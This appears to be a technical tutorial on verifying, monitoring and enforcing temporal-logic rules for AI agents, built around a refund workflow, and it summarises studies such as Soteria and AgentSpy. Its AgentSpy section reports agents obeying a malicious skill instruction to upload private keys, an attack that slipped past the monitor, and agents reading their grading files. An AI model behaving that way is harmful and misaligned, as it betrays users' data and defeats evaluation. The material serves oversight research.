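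In this workflow, the identity rule is that if the agent has paid, it has checked the identity. The rule holds at the start, when the agent hasn't paid. It also holds in a state where the stage is pay and the agent has neither checked nor paid, though a payment from that state would break it. No run reaches that state, but a proof that treats each step separately can't rule it out.

The remedy is to prove more. We add a second statement, that at the stage pay the agent has checked the identity, and prove the two together:

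- A successful check makes both statements true.
- A failed check changes neither "checked" nor "paid" and doesn't lead to the stage pay.
- When a payment goes through, the second statement guarantees that the agent has checked the identity, so the first remains true.
- The other three steps change neither "checked" nor "paid", and none of them enters the stage pay from another stage.

The identity rule therefore holds in every run. The proof doesn't depend on the number of tries, so it would be the same for three million.

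### A ranking function for closing the case

To prove that the case eventually closes (F done), we need a ranking function, which gives each state a natural number that measures its distance from the goal. An invariant isn't enough, because an agent can stay at the first stage forever without breaking any invariant of this kind.

| State | Rank |
|---|---|
| ask, 3 tries left | 5 |
| ask, 2 tries left | 4 |
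| ask, 1 try left | 3 |
| pay | 2 |
| answer | 1 |
| closed | 0 |

Every step before closing, except a timeout, lowers the rank. Three failed checks take it from 5 to 4, 3 and then 1, and a successful check takes it to 2. Because the rank is a natural number that starts at 5, the case closes after at most five such steps. The longest route is two failed checks, a successful one, a payment and a reply.

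A timeout leaves the rank at 2, so a run in which the payment tool times out forever never closes the case. We have to exclude such runs by assuming weak fairness for the payment. The payment stays possible throughout the stage pay, so under this assumption it eventually goes through and lowers the rank. We also assume that the workflow doesn't stop while a step is possible.

The liveness proof also needs the invariant that at least one try is left whenever the agent is at the stage ask. If the agent could be there with no tries left, a failed check would take the count to −1, and the rank could keep falling below zero without the case ever closing.

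Alpern and Schneider show that, for all properties given by deterministic Büchi automata, invariants are enough to prove safety, while proving liveness also takes a ranking function. The rank has to fall only while the automaton is in a set of non-accepting states that it could circle forever. For the reply rule, this is the state "waiting". Once a reply arrives, the next request can start from a high rank again, so the method also works for a service desk that never shuts. In their version every action must lower the rank, so timeouts need the extra argument from fairness.

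### Searching for bad states and bad cycles

A model checker replaces these hand-made proofs with a search through the system's states. In Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Edmund Clarke, one of the method's inventors, lists among its advantages that the user doesn't construct a proof and that, if the requirement fails, the checker produces a run that shows why.

For an invariant, the checker starts at the initial state, follows every possible step, and records each new state until it finds a bad state or has no new states left to visit. In the refund workflow, it visits eight states and finds no bad state. Suppose a programming error sends the customer to the pay stage after the third failed check. The search then finds a counterexample, which is a finite path of three failed checks and a payment that ends in a bad state.

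A run that violates F done is infinite, so the checker can't follow it to the end. But in a system with finitely many states, such a run must visit some state twice, and the stretch between the two visits can repeat forever. So the checker only needs to look for a path that leads into a cycle, where the good event occurs in neither the path nor the cycle. In the refund workflow, a successful check leads to the pay stage, where the timeout forms a one-step cycle. A checker that assumes weak fairness for the payment ignores this cycle and finds no other. Clarke quotes Gregor Bochmann, who worked on communication protocols in the 1970s, as saying that deadlocks were "easy to characterize" but undesirable loops were difficult.

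Cycle searches also work badly with some of the optimizations that make large searches feasible. Murphi, a model checker from Stanford University, is widely used to verify the protocols that keep processors' caches consistent. Its developers added liveness checking and fairness in the early 1990s but left them out of later releases because the algorithm conflicted with important optimizations, particularly symmetry reduction. Symmetry reduction avoids searching equivalent parts of the state space more than once, as Miller, Donaldson and Calder explain in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*.

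Symmetry reduction can conflict with liveness checking. Given two identical refund agents, A and B, it merges "A waits while B pays" with "B waits while A pays". The merged system then stays in a single state whether the agents take turns or A waits forever, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. A search for a state in which both agents pay at once still works. The manual for TLC, a checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, tells users not to combine symmetry with liveness checking, according to the forum thread *Symmetry and Liveness* (2015). *On the Verification of Temporal Properties* (Godefroid and Holzmann, 1993) presents its algorithm's compatibility with two other memory-saving techniques as an advantage.

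*Life, Death, and the Critical Transition*, a 2007 paper on distributed systems, states that checkers running real code could not verify liveness at all, because they would have to find an infinite execution. It instead offers heuristics that find many liveness violations.

### Turning a cycle search into a state search

Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, let a tool that can only search for bad states check liveness as well. They add two things to the system:

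- A memory slot, empty at first. At any one moment of the run, the checker may store the current state there, and it can't change the slot afterwards.
- A flag that turns on when the good event happens.

A state of the enlarged system is bad if the current state equals the stored one and the flag is still off, because the run has then completed a cycle without the good event. The search tries storing the state at every moment, so it finds such a cycle if one exists. In the refund workflow, it can store the state when the run reaches the pay stage, and the current state matches the stored one after one timeout.

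Each fairness condition needs one more flag, which turns on if the cycle contains a state that meets the condition. A match counts as bad only if all these flags are on. Weak fairness for the payment requires the workflow to be outside the pay stage infinitely often. The timeout cycle never leaves that stage, so the flag for this condition stays off. No bad state is therefore reachable, which proves F done.

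This method makes the search larger. A system with R reachable states can grow to 2R(R + 1), which is 144 for the refund workflow and about two trillion for a system with a million states. Each fairness condition can double that number. In practice the extra work may be much smaller, because many checkers handle large sets of states at once. Biere and colleagues tested the method on the FireWire standard for connecting devices, which requires the devices to elect a leader eventually. On the correct protocol, the method took up to six times as much time and memory as a dedicated liveness check. On a version with a bug, it took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, but the counterexamples it finds are always as short as possible.

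Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner describe a different approach called k-LIVENESS. It rewrites the requirement and its fairness conditions in the form F G q, then tries to show that q is false at most k times, which is a safety property for any fixed k.

F done is still a liveness property. The construction of Biere and colleagues changes the system as well as the requirement, and it relies on the system having finitely many states. An auditor who sees only a log can't use it, because the agent may have been in different states when it produced two identical log entries.

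### How large an automaton for bad prefixes must be

The search for bad states works directly for invariants. For other safety properties, the checker runs the system alongside an automaton that reads finite prefixes and accepts bad ones, and it searches for a point at which the automaton accepts. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) shows that an automaton that accepts every bad prefix can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the property, and that its size can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula for the property.

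Their argument can be illustrated with an agent whose log records only consultations with any of n departments and escalations of the case. Right after the first escalation, the agent must consult a department it hasn't consulted before. Most violations are easy to recognize, because the agent escalates again or returns to a department it has already consulted. But if it consulted all n departments before escalating, the escalation itself completes a bad prefix, since no new department is left. To accept that prefix, the automaton must keep track of which departments the agent has consulted, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets, or more than a million for 20 departments.

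A checker can wait one more event before reporting a violation. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "fine" if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every run that violates the property, though not necessarily the shortest one. In the example, a fine automaton guesses in advance which department the agent will repeat, so it needs only about n states.

Kupferman and Vardi show that, for the safety formulas people naturally write, a fine automaton is no harder to build than the ordinary automaton for violations, which is exponential in the size of the formula. This holds even for some redundant formulas, such as G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which is equivalent to G p. A fine automaton for this formula can wait one step after p fails, because the next state shows that q isn't both true and false. The exceptions are formulas they call pathologically safe and consider needlessly complicated. Each has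 a violating run in which no finite prefix makes the violation clear without further reasoning about the formula. Whether every safety formula has a fine automaton of manageable size remained open until Kupferman and Lampert proved, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, that a single exponential is always enough.

### Soteria: verifying an agent's plan

The refund workflow has fixed steps, but an agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it runs. *Soteria*, published in November 2026, makes the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph in which each edge can carry a tool call and a condition for taking that edge. Dafny, an automated verifier, checks that every call meets the tool's stated preconditions, that the plan makes "progress", and that every path through it obeys the policy rules. If a check fails, the model receives the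 reason and tries again, up to eight times.

In one example, a plan for cancelling an airline reservation looks up the booking, works out its age, and cancels if it is less than a day old. The verifier rejects this plan because the policy also requires a check that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights.

The rules can require follow-ups, such as reading a file back after writing it. On infinite runs, this is a recurrence property. But every path through a plan ends, so the verifier doesn't need a ranking function. It can record the calls along each path and check at the end whether every write has a later read.

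The progress check tests whether each intermediate stage is reachable and whether at least one outgoing edge is always open there. It doesn't prove that the plan finishes, because a plan that alternated between two stages forever could pass both tests. Soteria ensures termination with a separate restriction, rejecting any plan that contains a cycle. The length of the longest remaining path then serves as a ranking function, because it decreases with every step. Together, the progress check and the ban on cycles guarantee that a plan, if followed, reaches an end. They don't guarantee that the task gets done, because the plan may end by giving up, for example when the policy doesn't permit the cancellation.

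The evaluation covers 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 from τ²-Airline, 114 from τ²-Retail and 43 from Toolathlon, which tests long procedures with many tools. Soteria had no violations with any of the four language models tested, so its conformance was 100%. The baselines (the unguarded models and three kinds of run-time guardrail) reached at most 93%. The next table shows task success, the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, with the best baseline in brackets.

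| Model | τ²-Airline | τ²-Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

Soteria has the highest success in all twelve comparisons, but it fails more than 80% of Toolathlon tasks. If we ignore violations, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of Toolathlon tasks unguarded and 18.6% with Soteria. Most figures come from a single attempt per task. When GPT-5.4-mini repeated the airline tasks five times, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best guardrail 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

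The verified plans contribute little to the perfect conformance. Soteria also has a monitor that checks each proposed call during the run and blocks it if it would break a rule. Without this monitor, agents with verified plans conformed in only 80% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 74% and 54% for agents with unverified plans.

The monitor blocks violations of the same 98 formulas that define conformance, so a perfect score on all but two of them follows from the design. Those two require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Blocking a call can't make the agent do this, so the absence of violations of these two rules reflects what the agent did in the test runs.

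### What the proof assumes about the language model

A proof about a plan applies to the run only under several assumptions. The formulas must express the policy correctly, and Soteria's developers had to correct some formulas and add others while auditing their results. The tools must behave as described. Where a plan relies on a language model's judgement, such as choosing suitable flights, the model's answer must meet a stated condition. Soteria checks the tools' results and the model's answers during the run, and stops if a tool doesn't behave as described or the model repeatedly gives answers that fail the condition.

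The largest assumption is that the model follows the plan. Soteria's normal mode gives the model the plan as a list of remaining steps but lets it call other tools. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that isn't the plan's next step. Even in strict mode, if a tool call fails because of a network timeout, the model stays at the same stage and may try again. A plan without cycles can therefore produce a run that has a cycle, as with the timeouts in the refund workflow.

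A designer can prove a safety requirement without assumptions about the model's choices by showing that the invariant holds for every choice the surrounding program allows. Suppose a language model picks each step of the refund workflow and may also look up the order at any stage. A lookup changes none of the four variables, so the proof of the identity rule still holds, whatever steps the model picks.

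The liveness proof now fails, because a model that looks up the order forever never lowers the rank. To repair it, we must assume that the model eventually takes a step that stays available. The shop can support the corresponding assumption about the payment tool with records of past outages and repairs, but the assumption about the model concerns the very behaviour in question, and analysing the workflow cannot justify it. A limit on the number of steps, such as the 100 per task in Soteria's tests, guarantees that the run ends, but the case may still be open when it does.

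## Monitoring a requirement while the agent runs

A monitor reads a run as it unfolds and gives verdicts on whether the run satisfies a property. It needs no assumption about how a language model chooses its steps, because it reads the steps the model has taken. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, note that monitoring works even on black boxes, systems for which nobody has a model to analyse. Monitoring is also easier than model checking, because it checks whether one run satisfies the property rather than whether all of a system's runs do. However, the verdict covers only that run, and the monitor has to reach it from the prefix seen so far.

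### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues give a monitor three possible verdicts on a property P after a prefix α:

- Violated: no continuation of α is in P, so α is a bad prefix.
- Satisfied: every continuation of α is in P, so α is a good prefix.
- Undecided: some continuations of α are in P and others are not.

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, so monitoring can stop once either is reached. Bauer and colleagues think a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead operators, who need to know whether a requirement is certainly met or just not broken yet. Their example is a rule for C++ programs that no thread may start before initialization is complete, which has the same form as ¬refund U auth. After req, that formula is undecided. A check then satisfies it, while an unchecked refund violates it.

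The monitor uses one Büchi automaton for the formula and one for its negation. We remove from each automaton the states from which it could no longer accept any run. The monitor feeds the log to both and tracks every state each could be in. An unchecked refund leaves the formula's automaton with no possible state, so the verdict is "violated". A check with no earlier refund leaves the negation's automaton with no possible state, so the verdict is "satisfied". As long as both automata have a possible state left, the verdict is "undecided".

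A monitor of this kind gives its verdict at the shortest good or bad prefix, whereas the fine automata of Kupferman and Vardi may report a violation later. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential by computing the states during the run.

An operator who runs a separate monitor for each requirement can miss a breach. For example, the accounting and fraud teams' conflicting rules about closing cases together forbid every unchecked refund. After the events req, refund, a monitor for the conjunction of the two rules reports a violation, but two separate monitors never reach a verdict, because each rule alone is a liveness property.

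A monitor can't always work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) explain why with disjunctions in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Before the first event, F reply ∨ F ¬reply is already satisfied, because every step either contains a reply or doesn't, while F reply ∨ F done is undecided. Yet the parts of both formulas are all undecided at that point. Amjad and colleagues conclude that "undecided" is the absence of a truth value and not a third one. They combine sets instead of verdicts. For a disjunction, they take the runs that satisfy either part and add every prefix whose continuations are all among those runs.

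Many monitors rewrite the formula after each event instead of building an automaton in advance, a method called formula progression. After req, the reply rule becomes F reply ∧ G (req → F reply), and a reply removes the first conjunct again. An unchecked refund turns the identity rule into "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that the method never gives a wrong verdict, and that it finds every verdict if the program that simplifies the formulas is powerful enough. Xiao and colleagues use it for their contracts and acknowledge that it can report a violation later than the first bad prefix. To avoid this delay in the two-team example, the simplifier would have to detect that no run satisfies the remaining formula.

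### Splitting "undecided" in two

The reply rule is undecided both after req and after req, reply, though only the first log leaves a customer waiting. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer and colleagues therefore use four verdicts, two of them for undecided cases. In the version that Xiao and colleagues apply to agents, one undecided verdict means that the log would satisfy the formula if the run ended now, and the other means that it would not. We call these "met so far" and "unmet so far". The table follows a monitor through each event of the run req, auth, refund, reply, done.

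| New event | ¬refund W auth (safety) | F done (guarantee) | G (req → F reply) (recurrence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| req | Met so far | Unmet so far | Unmet so far |
| auth | Satisfied | Unmet so far | Unmet so far |
| refund | Satisfied | Unmet so far | Unmet so far |
| reply | Satisfied | Unmet so far | Met so far |
| done | Satisfied | Satisfied | Met so far |

The verdict on the identity rule becomes "satisfied" at the second event and is final, because the check permits every later refund. If the agent had paid first, the verdict would have been "violated" from that event on. Some other safety properties never reach "satisfied". For example, an agent can at any time break the rule against paying and answering in the same step, so the monitor reports "met so far" until a breach occurs.

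The monitor gives no final verdict on the reply rule even when the case closes, because it allows for every continuation of the run, including one in which another request follows `done`. If the operator tells the monitor that the run has ended, the rule's current status becomes the final verdict.

For the reply rule, the status is "met so far" exactly after the clear prefixes. A run satisfies the rule if that status keeps returning forever, which nobody can tell from a finite log. For some requirements, the status carries no information. Suppose a session must eventually settle on using French or on not using it (F G french ∨ F G ¬french). Every log ends either in French or not in French, so the status is "met so far" after every event, even if the session keeps switching forever.

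### Monitorable properties

To determine when it is worth continuing to monitor, Pnueli and Zaks define a property as monitorable after a prefix if some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no such continuation exists, and call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

All safety properties are monitorable. If every continuation of a prefix satisfies the property, the prefix is already good. Otherwise some continuation violates the property, and following that run far enough produces a bad prefix. Guarantee properties are monitorable too, because the same argument applies to their negations with the two final verdicts swapped.

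Obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties, are also monitorable. We can extend any prefix until the first of the combined properties has a final verdict, then extend it further until the second has one, and so on. Earlier verdicts stay final, so we eventually have a verdict on every part and therefore on the whole obligation property.

A monitor may never reach a verdict, even if one remains possible throughout the run. An example from Bauer and colleagues can serve as a rule about delays: ((wait ∨ lookup) U reply) ∨ G wait. The agent may only wait or look up orders until it replies, and it may put off the reply forever only if it does nothing but wait. An agent that waits forever satisfies the rule, and one that looks up orders forever violates it, but the monitor reaches no verdict during either run. A run that never produces a verdict always satisfies a safety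 property and always violates a guarantee property, but it can satisfy or violate this rule.

The requirement G F report, which means that the agent reports infinitely often, isn't monitorable. Any finite log can be followed by a report at every step, which satisfies the requirement, or by no further reports, which violates it. Every prefix is therefore ugly, meaning that no finite continuation can settle the verdict. The reply rule isn't monitorable either, because a breach or compliance can't be established from any finite log.

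Some properties above the obligation class are still monitorable. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) recounts that Falcone and colleagues at first equated the monitorable properties with the obligation properties, and later corrected this. A counterexample is "every request gets a reply, unless a human takes over the case at some point", or F takeover ∨ G (req → F reply). On runs without a takeover, it is equivalent to the reply rule, so it isn't an obligation property. It is monitorable because a takeover can happen after any log, and would satisfy the requirement whatever happens afterwards.

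A requirement can therefore be monitorable even if the monitor can never reach a final verdict on part of it. For example, adding a ban on forbidden actions to the reply rule gives G ¬bad ∧ G (req → F reply). This conjunction is monitorable because a forbidden action at any point would conclusively violate it, but the monitor still can't reach a final verdict on the reply rule.

Other definitions of monitorability are stricter. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* considers the requirement that failure never occur and success eventually be reached, which has the same form as F done ∧ G ¬bad. This requirement is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, but not under several definitions that admit only safety properties, or only some of them. These stricter definitions suit an operator who wants to catch every violation, because a run that never succeeds violates the requirement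 but has no bad prefix. Amjad and colleagues arrange several definitions of monitorability in a hierarchy and check their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Classes based on the possible verdicts

In *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, Doron Peled and Klaus Havelund sort properties directly by what a monitor can conclude. One criterion is whether all, some or none of the violating runs ever receive the verdict "violated". The other is whether all, some or none of the satisfying runs ever receive "satisfied". Together they give nine groups, shown here with examples from the refund agent.

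| | All satisfying runs get "satisfied" | Some do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All violating runs get "violated"** | X reply | ¬refund W auth | G ¬(refund ∧ reply) |
| **Some do** | ¬refund U auth | ((wait ∨ lookup) U reply) ∨ G wait | F done ∧ G ¬bad |
| **None do** | F done | F refund → F auth | G (req → F reply) |

The top row contains the safety properties, the bottom row the liveness properties, and the left column the guarantee properties. The right column contains what Peled and Havelund call "morbidity" properties, which mirror liveness because every prefix can be continued in a way that violates the property. The middle cell had no name, so they called it "quaestio", Latin for "question".

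Every property in the top row or the left column is monitorable. In the bottom right cell, a monitor can never reach a verdict, so there is no point in starting one. The other three cells each contain both monitorable and non-monitorable properties. For example, F done ∧ G ¬bad is monitorable, but the shop's two original rules together, (¬refund W auth) ∧ G (req → F reply), belong in the same cell and are not. Before the identity check, a monitor can catch an unchecked refund. After the check, only the reply rule is undecided, and a monitor can never reach a final verdict on it.

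Peled and Havelund call such properties weakly monitorable and recommend monitoring them for as long as a verdict remains possible. Their algorithm shows the operator during the run which final verdicts can still occur and when to stop monitoring. Deciding in advance whether an LTL formula is monitorable can take memory exponential in the formula's length, but most specifications are short enough that this is manageable.

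### Prohibitions and duties

The monitoring tool AgentSpy (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) separates prohibitions, such as "never read a private key", from duties, such as "use the guidance that the developers supplied". A single action can prove that the agent has broken a prohibition, so AgentSpy raises an alert. The agent has failed a duty only if the run ends without the required action, so AgentSpy waits until the end to report a score.

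Bühler and colleagues compare prohibitions and duties to safety and liveness, which is a close but not exact match. Each of AgentSpy's prohibitions concerns a single action, but a safety property can also depend on what happened earlier, as the identity rule does. A duty to consult a document at some point is a guarantee property, so a monitor can confirm it as soon as the agent opens the file.

AgentSpy reads system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. The agent's log contains much less. In one example, the agent follows a malicious instruction to run a script that uploads the user's private keys. The agent's log shows one command that ended normally, while the system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to an unknown server.

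To test the prohibitions, Bühler and colleagues took five attacks that hide in the skills an agent uses, one from each of five categories. They ran each attack task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these and raised no false alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, which added a malicious address to the settings of the version-control program Git. AgentSpy missed it because no rule covered that action, which does harm only when the agent later sends code to the address.

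For the duties, Bühler and colleagues had three models attempt 77 tasks three times each, and looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three attempts passed the tests. Two of the researchers inspected the reports by hand. In 15 combinations (17%), the agent reached a result without the supplied guidance in at least one run. In 16 (18%), it did something unrelated to the task, and in 6 of those it read the files used to grade it. AgentSpy's score for the first question is the share of the guidance files the agent used, which was often as low as 1 in 14 for a task on checking citations. A low score doesn't prove a failure, because an agent can solve many tasks properly in another way, so people still had to judge the results.

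Xiao and colleagues also found breaches that outcome tests miss. They checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-Bench against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but there was no task it completed all four times without breaking a rule. Most of this drop comes from breaches of the rule against calling a tool and addressing the user in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97–99% of its successful runs.

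For safety properties, Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during the session and checking the finished log find the same breaches, as long as the contract's assumptions hold. Response rules also need a check just before the session ends, when their monitor lists every pending response and prompts the agent to supply it. Some contracts avoid this wait by requiring the response as the agent's next action. Some monitors also estimate the risk of a breach before it happens.

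### Finding follow-ups that nobody wrote down

All these monitors need a formula or a rule. For coding agents, often nobody has written down which follow-ups a task requires, so a monitor must first infer them. Feng and colleagues studied how often agents leave such follow-ups undone and how well language models can detect the omissions.

For the first question, they used SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. It can test security only if the code works, so they excluded runs that failed the functional tests. They then used the model GPT-5.6-Sol to read each run that failed the security tests and label the cause as a forbidden action, a missing follow-up or both.

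| Share of runs with working code | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the security tests | 80.77% | 75.82% |
| Missing follow-up | 56.92% | 45.60% |
| Forbidden action | 30.00% | 33.52% |

These percentages depend on how the annotating model described each failure. In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup program but didn't add a check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login stayed usable. Feng and colleagues count the check as a missing follow-up. A stricter rule could forbid finishing the task with insecure login code, which would make the same failure a forbidden action. A guard that only looks for suspicious commands would miss the failure under either description.

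For the second question, Feng and colleagues built a separate benchmark, ObligationBench, from real runs on programming and terminal tasks. It has 120 runs with at least one missing follow-up (339 missing follow-ups in total) and 120 runs with none. GPT-5.6-Sol proposed these labels too, but two experienced engineers reviewed and corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the runs before discussing their differences.

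Each model under test received a task and a finished run, and had to list the follow-up actions that were missing. Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, 48.97% of the missing follow-ups. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with missing follow-ups. Three models built specifically as guards found at most 5.60%. All the models saw the whole run, so they missed follow-ups because they failed to recognize that the actions were due, not because the actions might still come.

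Feng and colleagues found that five models, on average, caught fewer missing follow-ups when more actions came between the event that made the first follow-up due and the end of the run. The models found 42.82% with at most four actions in between and 25.48% with more than sixteen. They also found 58.33% when one follow-up was missing but only 23.56% when five were. An automaton for a response rule doesn't have this weakness, since it stays in the "waiting" state however many events follow, but someone has to supply the rule first.

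Feng and colleagues also trained a small model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. It found 57.52% of the missing follow-ups and gave a fully correct list in 21.67% of cases. It falsely reported a missing follow-up in about 11% of the runs where nothing was missing, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 4.8.

They then tested whether such lists help an agent that is still running. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, worked on 186 SusVibes tasks. When it first tried to stop, it received a list of what the guard model had flagged as missing. Without help, it produced working and secure code in 6.5% of tasks. A general reminder to recheck security raised this to 8.1%, a list from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4%, and a list from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The share of tasks with working code barely changed. Even with ObligationGuard's lists, more than 40% of the working solutions were insecure.

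## Enforcing a requirement by intervening in the run

A monitor that reads the log can report an unchecked refund only after the agent has paid it. An enforcer sits between the agent and its tools, so it receives each action before the action takes effect and can block it, delay it or add another. The requirements an enforcer can guarantee depend on the information it has about the run and on how it can change the run.

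### Enforcers that can only stop the run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed the simplest kind of enforcer. It watches a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and the security checks in operating systems work this way. The enforcer knows nothing about the program's code, so it can't predict what the program will do or what it might have done instead. Schneider derives three conditions that a rule must meet:

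1. The rule must judge each run by itself, because the enforcer sees only one run. This excludes non-interference, which compares runs.
2. If a finite run breaks the rule, so must every continuation of it. The program may stop at any moment, so the enforcer can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will repair it. The requirement ¬refund U auth fails this condition. A run that ends after req breaks it, because the check never happened, but req, auth satisfies it.
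3. The enforcer must be able to reject every violating run after finitely many steps. The requirement that refunds eventually stop, F G ¬refund, fails here. Every finite run complies with it, since the refunds have stopped by the time the run ends, so a run with endless refunds never gives the enforcer a reason to act.

The third condition implies that every violating run has a prefix that already breaks the rule, and the second implies that no continuation of that prefix can comply. Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

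The enforcer can use the safety property's automaton directly. For the identity rule, it runs the automaton with the states "unchecked" and "checked" alongside the agent and stops the agent if the automaton has no transition for the next action. The identity rule is a form of history-based access control, where permission for an action depends on earlier actions. Basin (2012) gives this kind of access control as an example of what such enforcers can handle.

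Schneider also describes a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. An enforcer can block every other action, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

Many guards for AI agents return an error message instead of stopping the run, so that the model can propose a different action. Schneider considers this response too and finds that allowing it doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules.

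### Safety properties that escape

Some safety properties can't be enforced because the enforcer can't prevent the bad step. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a given number of seconds. This is a safety property, like "reply within 10 steps", but time keeps passing after the enforcer stops the program, so the wait still exceeds the limit.

If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the rule becomes enforceable in Schneider's model, because a stopped run there is a finite sequence with no further steps. If we instead extend a stopped run with empty states, as we do for an agent that crashes, stopping the run leads to a violation. The person waiting never gets the resource under either convention.

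Some events, like the passage of time, are beyond an enforcer's control. The refund agent's enforcer can block a refund, but it can only observe a customer's message or an operator's stop order. It therefore can't guarantee the safety property "No customer ever types a card number into the chat". In general, an enforcer that leaves compliant runs alone can guarantee a safety property only if it can always block the step that completes a bad prefix.

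The enforcement mechanism must also detect every way of reaching that step. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send one.

The enforcer also cannot guarantee the rule G (stop → X done), because it cannot insert actions. After a stop order, it can block a refund but cannot close the case.

### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

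Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave enforcers this power by modeling them as edit automata. An edit automaton responds to each proposed action by either suppressing it or inserting an action of its own and then considering the proposed one again. It can also use these two operations to let an action through, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or to stop the agent, by suppressing every action from then on.

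An enforcer this powerful could satisfy almost any rule by replacing the agent's run with a harmless one. Ligatti and colleagues therefore require it to be sound, meaning that the run it outputs always complies, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if it already complies.

Their method buffers the agent's actions. While the run so far doesn't meet the requirement, the enforcer holds the actions back but makes it appear to the agent that they have happened. As soon as the run meets the requirement, the enforcer releases them all in order. Database systems handle transactions similarly, recording intended changes first and making them visible once the transaction is complete.

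The method works for infinite renewal properties, which are those where an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. On a compliant run, the buffer keeps emptying, so the enforcer eventually releases every action. A violating run has a last compliant prefix, and the enforcer outputs nothing after it. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce every infinite renewal property, provided that the empty run complies and a program can decide whether a finite run does. The only other enforceable case they find is a corner case in which a prefix has exactly one compliant continuation, and the enforcer can compute that continuation and carry it out by itself.

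If Φ is the set of compliant finite runs, an infinite renewal property is R(Φ), so it is a recurrence property. In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) prove that the enforceable properties in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy are exactly the recurrence properties, which they call response properties. These include all safety, guarantee and obligation properties. Persistence properties such as F G ¬refund cannot be enforced unless they are also recurrence properties. Every finite prefix of a run with endless refunds complies, so the enforcer would release each refund as it came and let the whole violating run through.

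### A buffer at work

The enforcer that Falcone and colleagues construct turns each of a monitor's four verdicts into an operation:

- Violated: stop the agent.
- Unmet so far: hold the action in the buffer.
- Met so far: release the buffer and the action.
- Satisfied: release everything and switch the enforcer off.

Suppose the shop has the identity rule and also wants every refund to be followed by an explanation, G (refund → F reply). After a request arrives, the agent proposes auth, refund, reply and done.

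| Proposed action | Verdict | Released | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| auth | Met so far | auth | nothing |
| refund | Unmet so far | nothing | refund |
| reply | Met so far | refund, reply | nothing |
| done | Met so far | done | nothing |

The agent's run complies, so the enforcer releases it unchanged. If the agent proposes a refund before the check, the verdict is "violated" and the enforcer stops it. If the agent tries to close the case without an explanatory reply, both refund and done stay in the buffer, and the released run ends with auth. The enforcer withholds the payment until the agent writes the explanation but doesn't make the agent write it, so a customer whose agent never does gets no money.

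A buffer can also get stuck when cases overlap. Suppose the agent serves two customers at once and each refund needs its own reply:

refund₁, refund₂, reply₁, refund₁, reply₂, refund₂, reply₁, …

Every refund gets its reply, but after the first step at least one refund is always waiting. If a finite run complies only when every refund in it has a reply, the enforcer holds back this whole compliant run forever. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with programs that open and close resources, to show that some requirements of this kind are not infinite renewal properties. Yet the requirement meets the criterion of Falcone and colleagues, which requires only that every violating infinite run have a longest compliant prefix. Whether a buffer can enforce a requirement therefore depends on which finite runs count as compliant, as well as on the requirement's class over infinite runs. The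 shop can avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate buffer, which changes only the order of actions from different cases.

### When the agent needs the result

Buffering works only if the agent can continue while its actions are held back. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for actions that depend on an outside system. For example, an enforcer can't hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

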